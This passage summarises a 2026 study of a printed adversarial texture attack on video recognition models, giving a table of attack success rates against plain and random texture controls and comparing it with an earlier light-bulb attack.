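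Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, also designed a physical attack, but used a printed texture instead of the light bulb that Pony and colleagues used. An attacker sticks the texture on an object, and the same texture is meant to work as the object and camera move, and on videos the attacker has never seen. They optimised it with full access to each victim model, then tested it on 144 unseen clips from Something-Something V2 by drawing it into the frames so that it followed a real surface. The table gives attack success rates.

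| Victim | Optimised texture | Plain black texture | Random texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 34.7% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| VideoMAE | 17.7% | 10.8% | 1.8% |
| InternVideo2 | 25.7% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

These rates are far below those of attacks that can change every pixel of every frame. The controls make the results easier to interpret than the light bulb demonstration, for which Pony and colleagues gave no success rate. The optimised pattern clearly matters on V-JEPA 2 and InternVideo2, but on VideoMAE a plain black patch did more than half as much damage as the optimised one. Xia and colleagues also filmed 348 clips with printed textures on real objects to check the attack outside simulation.
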